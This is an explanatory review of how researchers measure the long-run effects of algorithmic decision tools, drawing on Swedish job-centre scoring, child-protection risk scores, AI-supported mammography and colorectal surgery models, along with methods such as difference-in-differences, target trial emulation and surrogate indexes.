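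A short follow-up makes sending people on courses look less effective than it may prove to be, and the caseworkers put 12.6 per cent of clients into programmes, compared with the 9 per cent the tool recommended. Rambjer estimates that most of the early loss came from which clients they picked, rather than how many. Even so, a course that looks like a mistake after six months may show a benefit in the third year. Payroll records should now cover almost four years after the last of these decisions, so researchers could check for later benefits.

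Caseworkers had to give a reason when they overrode a recommendation for private coaching, and their reasons suggest that bad forecasting was only part of the problem. In 502 cases they wrote that the client had a good chance of finding work alone, and those clients did so at a rate 6.8 points above the estimated average for all jobseekers. In another 195 cases the client had refused the coaching, and the rate was 32 points below that average. A caseworker who respects a refusal may be acting decently, but the override still counts as an error in the employment figures.

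Caseworkers' overrides also changed who got help. The tool recommended programmes for 16.1 per cent of immigrants and 6.6 per cent of people born in Sweden, a larger gap than Rambjer's estimates of their job prospects justified. Caseworkers narrowed the gap, mainly by sending more Swedish-born people to programmes, and the final shares were 15.3 and 12.7 per cent. The overrides lowered employment among Swedish-born people in the first six months and had no clear effect on employment among immigrants.

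### A lottery for the service the tool sent people to

Comparing caseworkers shows the effect of their overrides, but not whether the programmes worked. A trial of the largest programme, Rusta och matcha (roughly, "equip and match"), tested that. In this programme, private and other independent firms coached jobseekers for up to a year. The tool assigned these firms people with middling prospects, while those with better prospects were to search mostly alone and those with worse prospects were to get intensive support from the employment service.

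*En effektutvärdering av arbetsförmedling med fristående leverantörer* (Egebark, Laun and colleagues, 2024) reports that a lottery decided the cases of people whose scores fell close to one of the tool's cutoffs. The lottery covered 241,171 people between September 2020 and December 2022. It determined whether the tool recommended the service for about 95,000 of them, and how much the firm would earn for helping the rest.

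The researchers took their main outcomes from employers' monthly reports to the tax authority. The employment service kept its own register of people leaving for work, but the firms earned a bonus when a client found a lasting job, and they could remind clients to report one. Clients' jobs were therefore more likely to be recorded in that register than other people's, which would have made the firms' service look better than it was.

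People assigned to the service earned no more than the comparison groups after 6, 12 or 18 months. Among people with weaker prospects, slightly more of those assigned to the service had some wages at six months, but that difference had gone by twelve. According to a short summary with the same title from IFAU (2024), the government institute that led the evaluation, support cost about 46 per cent more than in the comparison group for people with better prospects and 70 per cent more for people with weaker ones. The second figure is so high partly because the comparison group with weaker prospects got little of the intensive support it was supposed to have.

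The score also determined how much a firm could earn for a client, up to 34,820 kronor in the tier with the best prospects and 61,760 in the tier with the worst. Clients whom the lottery placed in a tier that paid firms more did no better than similar clients in a tier that paid less.

Everyone in the trial had a score, so the trial tested the service and not the tool. It can't show whether choosing people another way would have produced a benefit, and it covers only people near the cutoffs.

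In March 2026 the Swedish employers' federation published a re-analysis, *Effektutvärdering av fristående leverantörers matchningsinsatser*, in which Angelov and Daunfeldt argue that low take-up hid a benefit. Among jobseekers with better prospects, 55 per cent of those the lottery assigned to the service used it, as did 24 per cent of their comparison group. If the service helps only those who use it, the complier effect is the difference in outcomes between the groups divided by the 0.31 difference in take-up, which makes it more than three times as large. Across both groups of jobseekers, 24 of the 30 complier estimates were positive, and several had intervals entirely above zero. Angelov and Daunfeldt also argue that the evaluation wrongly treated wide intervals as proof of no effect.

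Egebark and colleagues had answered part of this in a footnote to the original report. Dividing by take-up increases the margin of error by the same factor as the estimate. If the difference between the groups is 1 point with an interval from −1 to 3, the complier effect is about 3 points with an interval from −3 to 10, which is no stronger evidence of an effect. The extra cost per user also grows by the same factor.

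There are other reasons to give the count of 24 less weight. The 30 estimates include overlapping outcomes for the same people, such as earnings over 6, 12 and 18 months, so they tend to be positive or negative together. The lottery also changed when people started using the service. Across the trial, users assigned to the service began after 41 days on average, and users in the comparison groups began after 181. The division wrongly counts any benefit of starting sooner as an effect on people who would otherwise not have used the service at all.

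The federation is right that the trial does not rule out a worthwhile benefit to participants, and that the evaluation sometimes describes its results as effects of taking part. But an agency that refers people to a service needs to know the effect of referring them, including those who never turn up, and the original comparison is better for that. Angelov and Daunfeldt also object that staff of the employment service helped to evaluate its own policy. Three of the seven authors did work there, but they had registered their plan in advance and the main outcomes came from another authority. The federation may also have an interest in the result, since it represents private business.

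### Before and after a tool arrives

When all of a county's caseworkers get a tool on the same day, comparing the county's results before and after that date would attribute the effects of every other change in those years to the tool. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change over the same period in places without the tool. The invented figures below are for children reported to child protection services.

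| Hospital visit for an injury within two years of the report | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counties that adopted the tool | 8% | 6% | −2 points |
| Counties that did not | 7% | 6% | −1 point |

The estimated effect is −2 minus −1, or a fall of 1 percentage point. The two groups of counties can start at different levels, but the method assumes that their rates would have changed by the same amount without the tool. This is the parallel trends assumption. Researchers can't test it directly, because nobody knows how rates in the adopting counties would have changed without the tool. They can check whether rates in the two groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years, and whether the method produces an "effect" at a false adoption date when there was no tool.

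Introducing a tool can also change who is in the data. If it leads workers to investigate fewer low-risk families, the children they do investigate will be at higher risk on average than before, and will seem to fare worse. It is safer to follow every reported child, whether or not they are investigated.

Comparing counties that adopt the tool at different times takes more care. Suppose one county starts in 2020 and another in 2022, and injuries in the first are rising because the tool's benefit there is wearing off. An analyst who uses the first county as a comparison for the second will mistake that rise for the general trend and overestimate the tool's benefit in the second. Newer methods avoid this by comparing adopters only with counties that have not yet adopted.

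*Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) is the widest before-and-after study of child protection tools. It used about a million investigations in 121 American counties that introduced a tool between 2016 and 2019. It left out counties that never adopted one because they seemed too different to serve as a comparison. The study matched each child investigated in the year after adoption with children investigated in the same county the year before who had the same sex, race, type of reported maltreatment and history with the agency.

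After adoption, the share of investigations in which the agency confirmed maltreatment fell by 0.8 percentage points, from a national rate of around 20 per cent. Among the tenth of children at highest risk, the share rose by 2.1 points. The companies that supplied the tools keep their scores secret, so Eiermann built a substitute score to rank the children by risk.

When Eiermann moved the adoption date back a year as a test, the overall change in confirmations was close to zero, which supports the idea that the tools caused the fall. Eiermann also measured the share of children who had maltreatment confirmed again within twelve months, an outcome many of these tools were meant to prevent. That share rose by 1.3 points after both the real date and the false one. It was evidently rising anyway, so the increase shouldn't be attributed to the tools, but there is no sign that they reduced the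 share either.

The fall in confirmations is a little shaky. Eiermann's overall estimate is a fall of 0.8 points, but the simple average of the separate estimates for each tenth of the risk range is a rise of about 0.3 points. Eiermann matched each tenth separately, which may explain some of the discrepancy, but the overall result clearly depends on how the matching is done. Confirmations are also decisions by the agency, so a real fall could mean that fewer innocent families got into trouble or that workers missed more abuse.

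### Mornings with a score, afternoons without

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) seemed to have a better comparison. In December 2021, a large county in the western United States introduced a risk score, from 1 to 20, that predicted whether the agency would remove the child from home within two years. Because of a software fault, morning teams deciding which reports to investigate could see the score, but afternoon teams could not.

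The abstract describes a difference-in-differences study, which would compare the gap between mornings and afternoons before and after the launch. According to the limitations section, this was impossible because the timestamps were too unreliable to tell morning from afternoon sessions in the earlier period. The study therefore compares mornings and afternoons only after the launch, and the two differed in other ways. Afternoon teams, for example, had a higher share of children in both the lowest risk category (30 per cent against 27) and the highest (18 per cent against 16).

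In the main analysis of 6,845 cases, teams that used the score investigated fewer low-risk and medium-risk children, with no clear change for high-risk children. The effects were small, appeared mostly in the first months and then faded, even though staff consulted the score more and more often. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that workers may have learned what they could from the score, started to ignore it, or been using a model that had become less accurate. A long-run study based only on cases from the first few months would have overstated the tool's effect.

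Even the direction of the overall effect is uncertain. In the larger sample of 12,243 cases, morning teams investigated 48 per cent of children and afternoon teams 37 per cent, the opposite of what we would expect if the tool reduced investigations. Use of the tool is also associated with a fall of 3.2 points in the share of children reported again within two years in one table, but with a rise from 51 to 56 per cent in another. Neither comparison is reliable, because teams chose whether to consult the score. The Colorado trial is much stronger evidence on this kind of tool because a lottery assigned families and they kept their assignment.

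Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has the most closely studied tool of this type. Since 2016 its hotline staff have seen a score when deciding whether to investigate a report. According to Haim and Vaithianathan, a 2023 study by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan found that the tool narrowed the gaps between Black and white children in investigations, opened cases and removals from home. Vaithianathan also led the team that built the tool.

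Another group, led by Hao-Fei Cheng, credited the workers. It calculated in 2022 that following the score alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children investigated, while the workers' actual decisions produced a gap of 9. Both findings can be true, because the first compares decisions with and without the tool, and the second compares workers who had the tool with the tool alone. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova used a technical fault that had made the system display some wrong scores for a time. They found that workers were less likely to follow those scores than correct ones.

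These studies all measure what the agency did, and none shows whether children were safer or healthier years later. Babies the county scored in 2016 are now about ten, so researchers could use hospital and school records to study this. But every child reported in Allegheny since then has also been scored, so the comparison group would have to come from another county or from children reported earlier.

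### Matching people as if there had been a trial

When nothing close to chance decided who got a tool or service, researchers can match each person who got it with someone who didn't but had the same age, income, family and history beforehand. Target trial emulation, which the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins set out in 2016, is a way of doing this with fewer mistakes. Researchers first write the protocol for the trial they would have liked to run, including who is eligible, what the options are, when assignment happens, when follow-up starts and which outcome counts. They then follow it as closely as the registers allow.

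The start date causes the most problems. In an invented example, a child protection tool flags 1,000 families for a support programme with a three-month waiting list. The programme has no effect. During the wait, the agency removes children from 100 families, so those families never start it. Half of the other 900 join.

| | Families | Child removed within two years of the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Joined the programme | 450 | 45 (10%) |
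| Never joined, child removed during the wait | 100 | 100 (100%) |
| Never joined, child still at home after three months | 450 | 45 (10%) |

An analyst who counts removals from the date of the flag and compares families who joined with families who never did will find removal rates of 10 and 26 per cent. The programme has no effect, but it appears to prevent more than half of removals because families could join only if they had gone the first three months without one. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because in medical studies patients in the treated group can't have died before their treatment began.

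In a trial, follow-up would start when families were assigned to a group. To imitate that, the analyst could start at three months with the 900 families whose children were still at home, among whom the rates are equal. If the agency recorded its offers, the analyst could instead start follow-up at the flag and group families by whether the agency offered them a place. A more elaborate method enters every family in both groups at the flag, drops it from a group once its choices no longer fit that group, and gives more weight to similar families that remain.

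The same mistake can hide a benefit when the outcome is different. Jobseekers who find work in the first few weeks never start a course, so a careless comparison counts them all in the group that took no course.

Using the right dates does not correct for differences that no register records. If caseworkers offered places to the parents who seemed most willing to change, those families might have done better anyway. Matching families on what happened after the start date adds another bias. If a false accusation of fraud costs a family its savings, comparing it with families that are equally poor afterwards removes part of the damage from the estimate.

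### Child protection after the Dutch benefits scandal

That last danger matters for the best-known study of this kind. For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros, sometimes over small paperwork errors. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. That October, Statistics Netherlands counted 1,115 children of affected parents who had been placed away from home between 2015 and 2020. Many people concluded that the debts had caused these placements.

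The count could not settle that, because the affected families were more likely than others to be poor or headed by a single parent, and such families face more child protection measures anyway. In November 2022, Statistics Netherlands published a register study that compared them with unaffected families who had looked similar beforehand on characteristics such as income and household type. Affected families faced such measures more often than the population as a whole, but the comparison with matched families showed no sign that the scandal had raised their risk on average.

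Critics disputed that the data could support such a reassuring conclusion, and there are good reasons for caution. Parents were officially recognised as victims only if they came forward and went through a slow assessment, so the comparison group may have included families who suffered the same treatment, which would make the groups look more alike. The start of the harm is also hard to date, because a family's trouble could begin when the authority stopped its payments, well before the final demand arrived. If the matching used income or family circumstances from after that point, it would have paired victims with families who were struggling for other reasons. Many parents also wanted to know whether debt had led to the removal of particular children, and an average can't rule that out.

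The study measures something broader than the effect of an algorithm, though it is sometimes taken as evidence about one. From 2013 the tax authority used a model to score benefit applications, and staff checked those with the highest risk scores. The model took into account whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch data protection authority later found to be unlawful. Other parents came under suspicion without the use of a score, because investigators were looking into their childminding agency. In both groups, the ruinous debts arose because officials applied very strict repayment rules.

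The register study compared families by whether they had been harmed, not by how the authority had selected them. Measuring the model's effect would require exposure records for everyone it scored, including families that staff did not investigate. Researchers could then compare what happened to the children of applicants just above and just below the score at which staff opened a file.

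## Medicine: from detection rates to later disease and death

Doctors use many medical AI tools to find disease, and researchers usually judge these tools by how much disease doctors find with them. But finding more disease helps patients only if earlier treatment improves their outcomes.

### How finding more can mislead

Suppose 100 women have breast cancer, and without screening each would notice a lump at the age of 60. Treatment cures 60 of them and the other 40 die at 64, so 60 per cent are alive five years after diagnosis. Now suppose that radiologists using AI find all 100 cancers when the women are 58, but treatment works no better at that stage. The same 40 women still die at 64, six years after diagnosis, so five-year survival rises to 100 per cent even though no one lives longer. Epidemiologists call the two extra years between diagnosis and death the lead time.

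Overdiagnosis means finding a disease that would never have harmed the patient. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that a woman would die of something else before noticing them. Suppose radiologists screen 10,000 women and find 50 cancers, from which 10 of the women later die. With AI they find 64, but the additional 14 would never have caused symptoms. Ten women still die and 14 more have treatment they didn't need, yet the death rate among diagnosed women falls from 20 to 16 per cent.

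The results in both examples are misleading because the tool changes who gets a diagnosis and when. As with the loan applicants, the remedy is to follow everyone from the day of assignment. In the second example, this gives 10 deaths per 10,000 women with or without AI.

### The Swedish mammography trial

MASAI, short for Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence, was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. For the other half, a program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the program marked suspicious areas on mammograms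 that scored 8 or more.

The women did not know which group they were in. They could opt out at the screening visit, before they were randomly assigned, and 127 of the first 80,160 did.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reported the trial's workload results, and a second paper covered detection in the whole trial. In January 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson) reported the results on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings.

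| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI | Difference with AI (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists, first 80,020 women | 46,345 | 83,231 | 44% fewer |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 29% more (9% to 51% more) |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | 12% fewer (35% fewer to 18% more) |

False alarms were about equally common in both groups, at around 1.5 per cent of women.

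The rise in detection could include some overdiagnosis. Among the first 80,020 women, radiologists with AI found 41 more cancers, of which 22 were in situ, meaning that they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Some in situ cancers never spread, and Lång and colleagues noted the risk of overdiagnosis. An expert panel is more optimistic in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. It sees a sign of real benefit in the full trial, where most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But a small invasive cancer can also be harmless, so the type of tumour can't show whether the extra cancers were overdiagnosed.

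Following the women for longer would help distinguish earlier diagnosis from overdiagnosis. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a version of the journal's press release, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the comparison group, at screening or in the next two years. The AI group had 76 more at screening and 11 fewer afterwards, or 65 more in total. If AI only brought diagnoses forward, doctors should later find roughly 65 more cancers in the comparison group than in the AI group, and the totals would converge. A gap that lasted for many years would point to overdiagnosis.

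A cancer register can show overdiagnosis only while the comparison group is still screened without AI. Once a hospital uses AI for everyone, radiologists will find harmless cancers in the comparison group too, and the two groups' totals will converge even if there was overdiagnosis.

Overdiagnosis can also inflate sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that radiologists caught at screening. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without. If all 76 extra cancers were harmless and AI prevented no interval cancers, radiologists would still have caught 338 of 431 cancers, or 78.4 per cent. More than two thirds of the improvement would have appeared without any benefit to patients.

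### What the trial shows about interval cancers

An interval cancer is a breast cancer diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. It may have been too small to see at the screening, or radiologists may have missed it. When researchers re-examine the earlier mammograms, they find highly suspicious signs in about 20 to 30 per cent of cases. Interval cancers tend to be more advanced than those found at screening. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* describes a Norwegian study which found that women with interval cancers survived about as long as breast cancer patients who had not yet been invited to screening.

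The screening clinic may not learn of an interval cancer, because a woman who finds a lump can go to another hospital. Researchers therefore match the screened women to a cancer register and compare the date of each diagnosis with the dates of screening. The 2023 analysis by Lång and colleagues covered only cancers found at screening. They used the regional cancer register but also checked the medical records of every woman called back for tests, because cases reach the register late. This delay matters less after two years, because the Swedish national breast cancer register receives 98.5 per cent of its cases within a year, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*.

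Local records are less reliable. The British study *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found that screening services' databases could be missing interval cancers, so its researchers added known cases until each service's rate matched its rate in a national system. In MASAI, any missing cases were probably about equally common in both groups, because the women didn't know which group they were in.

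MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed mainly to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse than the usual method. The researchers decided in advance to accept up to 20 per cent more interval cancers because AI would save reading time. The upper end of the confidence interval was 18 per cent more, so the AI narrowly passed. Region Skane's *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)*, the trial's registration, states that AI would count as superior only if the interval cancer rate was lower by a statistically and clinically significant amount. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). If AI had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about four times in ten.

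The press release nevertheless stated that AI-supported mammography "reduces" cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12 per cent. It also highlighted a 27 per cent fall in aggressive interval cancers, from 59 to 43. With counts this small, a difference of that size would occur by chance more than one time in ten. Gommers and colleagues presented these counts only descriptively.

The trial provides good evidence that a clinic can cut radiologists' reading by over 40 per cent without a large rise in interval cancers. That is valuable where radiologists are scarce. However, the trial used only one type of mammography machine and one program, and most of the radiologists were experienced.

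A newer version of the program may not reduce interval cancers further. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, researchers ran two versions on old Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent with the older one. Both versions gave the top score to about 45 per cent of interval cancers. A hospital that tested the update only on cancers found at screening would see an improvement, although the update might do little for the women whose cancers radiologists miss.

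### How many deaths AI might prevent

*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that none of the three main MASAI reports measured deaths from breast cancer. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure" of these deaths, meaning an early outcome that can stand in for a later one (*'A second set of eyes'*). Even if she is right, few deaths are involved.

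The AI group had 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, or 21 fewer per 100,000. *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, in The ASCO Post, gives a 95 per cent interval from 70 fewer per 100,000 to 28 more. To estimate the effect on deaths, suppose that radiologists with AI caught the 21 cancers at screening, and that this gave the women the same prospects as other women with screen-detected cancers.

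*Long-term survival of interval breast cancers in breast cancer screening in Wales* (Fong, Evans and colleagues, 2012) followed women for at least ten years. By then, 27.6 per cent of those with interval cancers had died of any cause, compared with 18.4 per cent of those whose cancers radiologists had found at screening. These rates would give 21 × (0.276 − 0.184), or about 1.9, deaths prevented per 100,000 women screened. The table shows how this estimate changes with other assumptions, including Finnish ten-year death rates of 21 and 14 per cent from *Role of mammography screening as a predictor of survival*.

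| Change in interval cancers per 100,000 women | Assumed death rates | Deaths prevented per 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| 21 fewer | Welsh | 1.9 |
| 21 fewer | Finnish | 1.5 |
| 21 fewer | Welsh, but early detection saves every one of the 21 women | 5.8 |
| 70 fewer | Welsh | 6.4 |
| 28 more | Welsh | −2.6 (additional deaths) |

The Welsh gap may exaggerate the benefit of catching a cancer early, because many interval cancers grow quickly and would be dangerous whenever doctors found them. But *Comparison of Mortality Among Participants of Women's Health Initiative Trials* suggests that much of the danger depends on how far the cancer has developed. American women whose cancers appeared within a year of a clear mammogram had a 69 per cent higher risk of dying from breast cancer than women whose cancers were found at screening. After the researchers adjusted for tumour size and spread to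 the lymph nodes, the difference was 34 per cent and no longer statistically significant. The Welsh figures could also understate the benefit, since Niraula, Biswanger and colleagues (2020) found in *Incidence, Characteristics, and Outcomes of Interval Breast Cancers* that women in Manitoba with interval cancers were 3.5 times as likely to die from breast cancer as those whose cancers were found at screening.

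Linking MASAI's participants to the death register would not show whether AI support reduces deaths. The AI group had 11 fewer interval cancers, which would mean about one fewer death at Welsh death rates. At the same rates, about 74 of the 355 patients in the comparison group would die within about ten years, and the groups could easily differ by a dozen deaths by chance. Reliably detecting a difference as small as one death, or 1.9 per 100,000 women, would take about 60 million women in each group.

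The total benefit of AI could be larger than this. Some of the extra cancers that radiologists found with AI would otherwise have been found at the next screening, and treating them sooner might also save lives. Swedish women are due about 20 screenings between the ages of 40 and 74, and MASAI tested the effect of only one. If every screening prevented 1.9 deaths per 100,000 women, the total would be nearly 40 per 100,000. Researchers would have to keep women in the same trial group for many rounds of screening and combine trials from several countries to measure that.

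Older trials could measure deaths because they compared screening with no screening, a much bigger difference than one between two ways of reading a mammogram. In the Swedish two-county trial, breast cancer deaths fell among women offered screening, and the gap widened with another year of follow-up. Tabár, Faberberg and colleagues (1987), in *What is the optimum interval between mammographic screening examinations?*, also examined the deaths in that group. Among older women, many of those who died had refused screening, and few died of interval cancers. Among women who joined in their forties, the pattern was reversed. Better reading may therefore save more lives among younger women, while persuading non-attenders may matter more among older women.

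Researchers should count deaths from all causes as well as from breast cancer, because a doctor may record a death caused by cancer treatment under another cause. Hospital registers could show how many women in each group had surgery, chemotherapy or radiotherapy. Preventing two deaths per 100,000 would look less attractive if 100 more women had treatment they didn't need.

### Colonoscopy

AI also helps doctors find more polyps, which are growths in the bowel. In a trial at 12 English hospitals, doctors using AI found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 56.6 per cent of patients, compared with 48.4 per cent without it. But in a Spanish screening programme, doctors found advanced growths, the ones most likely to harm patients, in 34.8 per cent of colonoscopies with AI and 34.6 per cent without. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence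 in Gastroenterology*, review both trials and find little evidence that AI reduces later cancers or deaths. They also cite a combined analysis of 28 trials in which doctors using AI removed more harmless growths.

Most adenomas never become cancer, and those that do usually take many years, so estimates of the long-run benefit still come from simulations. The simulations must assume how many of the additional small polyps would have become dangerous, which the trials haven't measured. Researchers could link trial participants to cancer registers ten years later. But patients with polyps usually have colonoscopies more often afterwards, so any fall in cancer could come partly from the extra colonoscopies.

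### A Danish model and a new care pathway

The effects of AI-assisted decisions can be measured sooner in surgery, because complications appear within weeks. Danish researchers used register data on 18,403 people who had surgery for colorectal cancer to build a model that predicts a patient's risk of dying within a year. They checked it on another 806 patients, then used it in the care of 194. The model sorted these patients into four risk groups, and those at higher risk got more intensive care around the operation, such as physical training and dietary support.

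Severe complications occurred in 19.1 per cent of these patients, compared with 28.0 per cent of patients who had received standard care. *Artificial intelligence and computational prediction models for risk stratification* defines severe complications as a score above 20 on an index that combines all of a patient's complications. Medical complications fell from 37.3 to 23.7 per cent, and fewer patients had to return to hospital.

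Nikitaras, Tsoti and Pramateftakis (2026) explain in *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making* that the study can't show how much of this was due to the AI. The hospital introduced the model and the care packages together. Training and better nutrition might have helped just as much if surgeons had chosen the patients themselves. The study also compared results before and after the change, so other changes at the hospital could account for part of the improvement. Data from 18,403 register patients make the model's predictions more reliable, but the evidence of benefit comes from 194 patients.

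The University of Copenhagen's *Cancer patients experience fewer complications with help from artificial intelligence* reports that 32 to 36 per cent fewer patients had complications when the tool supported treatment decisions. Those percentages match the falls above, but they are for the whole package, and this design does not support attributing them to the AI alone.

A randomised trial now under way should separate the two. Zealand University Hospital's *The AIDPRO-CRC Trial* describes a plan to enrol 1,200 patients at seven Danish hospitals. A surgeon will rate each patient's risk, with the model's help in one group and without it in the other, and both groups will have access to the same four care packages. Any difference between the groups will therefore come from which patients get which package. A mistaken rating could do harm, because patients in the two highest-risk categories may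 wait another two to four weeks for surgery while they prepare.

The researchers sized the trial to detect a saving of about 95 dollars per patient rather than a fall in deaths, though they plan to analyse long-term survival later. Danish registers make that follow-up easy, but the trial is small for detecting a difference in survival. If 5 per cent of patients normally die within a year, 600 patients in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if the AI cut that rate to about 2 per cent. If the AI changes the package for only one patient in five, the death rate among those patients would have to fall by 15 percentage points to produce the same overall reduction.

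## Estimating long-run effects before the years have passed

Agencies often replace an AI model before anyone can observe its long-run effects. For the Swedish decisions of December 2026 mentioned earlier, one-year outcome data would be available in about April 2029, but three-year data only in 2031. By then the agency may have updated its model several times, and it will have had to make some decisions about the tool without the three-year data.

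Researchers therefore look for a surrogate, an early outcome that can stand in for a late one. For example, they can use interval cancers in place of deaths from breast cancer, or tumour size in place of survival.

### How a surrogate index works

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early outcomes into a single prediction of a long-run outcome. The method needs two sets of data. The new study records each person's early outcomes and whether they were assigned to the tool. An older cohort from the registries supplies both early and long-run outcomes, and the people in it don't need to have encountered the tool.

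Suppose the job centre wants to know how showing caseworkers a score affects employment after three years, but has only one year of data. Researchers sort people who lost their jobs in 2022 by their situation after one year, then calculate the share in each situation who were in work after three. They apply these rates to both groups in the new trial and compare the predicted totals.

| Situation after one year | In work after three years, older cohort | People in this situation, score shown | People in this situation, score hidden |
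|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent job | 80% | 350 | 300 |
| Temporary job | 60% | 250 | 200 |
| No job | 30% | 400 | 500 |
| Predicted to be in work after three years | | 550 | 510 |

The prediction for the first group is 350 × 0.8 + 250 × 0.6 + 400 × 0.3, or 550 people. The estimated effect is 4 percentage points, although the share with a job after one year differs by 10 points. The index gives a smaller figure because some people lose their early jobs and some who had no early job find work later.

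Real studies use many early outcomes and predict the late one with a regression or a machine-learning model. Let Y be the late outcome, S the early outcomes and X facts known beforehand, such as age. The surrogate index is the average late outcome in the older cohort among people with the same S and X:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Let T be 1 for people assigned to the tool and 0 for the rest. In a simple lottery, the estimated effect is

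τ = average of μ(S, X) where T = 1 − average of μ(S, X) where T = 0

If the index is a weighted sum of early outcomes, researchers can multiply the tool's effect on each outcome by that outcome's weight and add the results. Compared with having no job, a permanent job adds 50 percentage points to the predicted chance of work and a temporary job adds 30. The tool raised the share of people in each kind of job by 5 percentage points, so it raised the predicted chance of work by 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 = 4 percentage points.

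The method requires three assumptions. In the table, ⊥ means "is independent of", and G indicates which of the two datasets a person is in.

| Assumption | In symbols | Meaning in the job-centre study |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | T ⊥ (S(0), S(1), Y(0), Y(1)), given X, in the new study | Among similar people, chance decided who got the tool |
| Surrogacy | T ⊥ Y, given S and X, in the new study | Once researchers know someone's background and first-year record, knowing whether the caseworker saw the score does not improve the prediction |
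| Comparability | G ⊥ Y, given S and X | People with the same background and first-year record have the same prospects in both datasets |

The lottery ensures unconfoundedness. Researchers can't yet test the other two assumptions, comparability and surrogacy, because neither dataset contains both T and Y. A recession could break comparability by making first-year jobs less secure than they were for the older cohort. Surrogacy fails if the tool affects later employment in a way that isn't captured in the first-year record. It can also fail because of an unrecorded characteristic such as motivation. If the tool mainly helps less motivated people into jobs, having a job after one year is a weaker sign of lasting work for them than it was for the older cohort.

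### Tests on completed trials

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a programme that helped welfare recipients in California find work. In the late 1980s, a trial in Riverside county assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a comparison group. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside Riverside's later results and built an index from data on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, to see whether it could reproduce that figure.

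| Quarters of data used | Average effect on employment so far | Nine-year effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 2 | 8.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

With six quarters of data, the index came very close to the true long-run effect. An estimate that assumed the early effect would last would have been almost twice the true figure.

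The paper also reports that the index reduced standard errors by 35 per cent compared with using the actual nine-year outcomes. The index is more precise because it replaces each person's later career, which depends partly on luck, with an average. In the job-centre example, the index gives a 95 per cent interval of about 2.1 to 5.9 points, ignoring any error in the older cohort's rates. Actual employment among the same 2,000 people would give an interval of about −0.4 to 8.4 points around the same estimate.

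The California test was easier than predicting employment in the ninth year alone, because the nine-year average includes the six quarters used to predict it. About 30 per cent of the programme's total effect on employment occurred in those quarters. The researchers also needed the later data to know that six quarters were enough. A prediction based on only the first two quarters would have been about half the true effect.

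The researchers then restored the later Riverside results, which let them check the assumptions. Among people with the same record over the first six quarters, those in the programme did no better afterwards than the others, as surrogacy requires. Comparability failed, because employment was about 1 percentage point lower in Riverside than among people elsewhere with the same early record. This may have done little harm, since an error that is the same for both groups cancels out when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's.

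Much of the apparent precision comes from the assumptions. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same six quarters of data were compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) reports a broader test with less encouraging results. It used nine trials in Africa, Asia and Latin America that had followed people for 5 to 20 years. The trials covered cash grants, deworming, psychotherapy and other programmes. The researchers built each index from the trial's own comparison group, which should have made comparability a minor problem. Across 743 comparisons, the estimates were too low by 0.05 to 0.07 standard deviations on average, depending on the method used to build the index. The average true effect was 0.105, so the index missed roughly half of it. The standard errors for the researchers'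 preferred version were about half those from the actual outcomes.

Bernard and colleagues think the indexes were biased mainly because the surveys missed some of the ways the programmes helped people. They found no sign that indexes that predicted the late outcome more accurately were less biased. An index can predict very well who will be in work even if it leaves out what a programme changed.

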